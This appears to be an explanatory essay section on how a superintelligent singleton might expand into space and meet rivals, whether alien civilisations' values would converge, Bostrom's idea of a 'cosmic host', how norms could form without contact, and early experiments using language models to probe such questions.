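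The prospect of meeting rivals could also make a singleton rush to claim space, even if it has no rivals at home. If those rivals are distant, however, this is a weak reason to skip a few centuries of careful thought. Suppose a singleton expects to meet equally fast neighbours after a billion years. If it delays departure by a million years and they fill the gap, it loses only about 0.15% of its final territory. With a thousand-year delay, it would lose a thousandth of that.

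### Reasons to expect similar values

If civilisations mostly keep the values they start with, what happens when they meet depends on where those values came from. According to a 2025 argument, the history behind any space-faring civilisation is a sequence of races in which the winners take most of what is available. First, different kinds of biochemistry compete, then types of planet, species, regions, countries, companies and finally individuals. The people who matter most in the end are those with the most influence over their civilisation's first superintelligent systems. On Earth, there might be only ten such people, or perhaps ten thousand.

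Each race might narrow the range of likely winners. Carbon and water are common and chemically versatile, so life based on them may appear first and claim most of the space. A species probably has to be social and able to learn from others to build a technological civilisation. Its leading countries need science and large-scale trade, and its leading companies need people who can work together on complicated technology. Wars and environmental disasters could remove some of the civilisations that cooperate badly.

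Similar problems may also produce similar solutions. Anyone who delegates work needs a way to hold agents to account, and any group that builds something everyone can use has to deal with members who don't contribute. Norms about honesty, fairness and punishment might therefore appear on many worlds. Together, these filters would make the values of powerful aliens less varied than those of minds chosen at random from all possible minds.

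Nearly all the evidence for the filters comes from one planet, and some of them favour wealth or a hunger for influence at least as much as kindness. They also act in sequence on different things, so they are not equivalent to the ten rounds in the example above. Competition between regions, for instance, does not repeat the contest between species. If a species lost control of its AI, that might undo much of this filtering.

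Similar values do not guarantee peace either. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the example of superintelligences that all want high reward for themselves. Their preferences have the same form, but each wants the reward to go to a different agent. Two civilisations that care only about their own descendants could fight over every galaxy between them, whereas one that valued music and another that valued mathematics might find it easy to share.

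### The cosmic host

Bostrom's draft is mainly about how humanity should approach superintelligence if more powerful beings already exist. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of a simulation that humans live in. He thinks some such host probably exists, because it could exist in several separate ways. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

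Most of these possibilities involve no one a singleton from Earth could meet. Bostrom concedes that other civilisations in the observable universe are "arguably not even likely". The argument for a cosmic host therefore gives little reason to expect neighbours, although it suggests how powerful strangers might come to share rules.

Their preferences could converge because advanced societies develop in similar ways, or even because most of them lose control of their AI and the resulting systems happen to have the same goals. They could also disagree and still support common norms, just as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would force them to stop. Bostrom leaves open how unified the host would be, and allows that its members could be in outright conflict.

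Bostrom suggests that human values are fairly easy to satisfy, in the sense that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A civilisation with such values has little reason to risk what it holds in a war that could double its holdings. One that values every galaxy equally would be indifferent to a fair gamble of that kind, and would take it if the odds were slightly better and the fighting used few resources. Bostrom expects the host to prefer newcomers that are cooperative and easily satisfied. If so, a new singleton would have a practical reason to be both, as long as the host could reward or punish it.

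*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from March 2026, examines the assumptions behind this picture. The picture requires advanced civilisations to be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate and interested in events far away. Their preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The essay distinguishes norms, which last because several parties expect one another to follow them, from domination, where a stronger party can impose a rule with almost no effort or loss. The picture therefore depends on whether mature civilisations are roughly equal in power.

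The essay describes three ways norms could form. Civilisations in contact could negotiate, though long delays might make each deal a one-time exchange with no chance to respond to cheating. They could influence regions they don't control, if that takes fewer resources than conquest. Or they could cooperate without any contact, by reasoning about what similar civilisations would choose.

Delay is a less severe problem than it first seems, because colonies on either side of the border could exchange messages within years, even though the two capitals might be hundreds of millions of light years from it. If each colony carried its founders' values and had authority to bargain, the two sides could build up a long record of dealings. Each side would still find it difficult to check what the other was doing far behind the border, but an attack force from there would take a very long time to arrive.

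Civilisations can cooperate without contact only if they are closely similar. Suppose two distant civilisations, A and B, can each give up one unit of resources to provide the other with something worth three units. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will reason the same way and help if A helps, but only a 30% chance that B will help if A does not. Helping has an expected value to A of 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, compared with 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for not helping. With these payoffs, helping makes sense only if the two probabilities differ by more than about 33 percentage points. A also has to treat its own choice as evidence about B's, which some theories of rational choice reject. The 2026 essay describes this as the most speculative route, since very different civilisations might reason differently.

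### What anyone could check

Astronomers can test parts of this picture. Hanson and colleagues predict that if grabby civilisations change their territory too subtly for us to have noticed yet, the borders of that territory would form long circular arcs in the sky. Ivliev's quiet probes might have left artefacts in the solar system or signs of small-scale mining. Geologists and biologists can look for evidence that the supposed hard steps were easier than Carter's model requires.

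None of these observations would show what expanding civilisations want. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that simple reasoning can still narrow the possibilities, and that it matters whether a meeting would bring cooperation or conflict. A reader replies that current ideas about alien life are largely guesswork, and that a superintelligence descended from humanity would be much better placed to answer the question.

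The 2026 essay proposes using today's language models to study whether artificial minds converge on cosmic norms. In its early tests, different model families had distinct tendencies, and most models still expressed human-centred views even when their instructions encouraged a wider outlook. A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, warns that the models may be matching patterns instead of reasoning, and that perhaps nobody can say much that is rigorous or falsifiable about a superintelligence's character. Because these models were trained on human writing, even perfect agreement among them would be weak evidence about minds with a different history.
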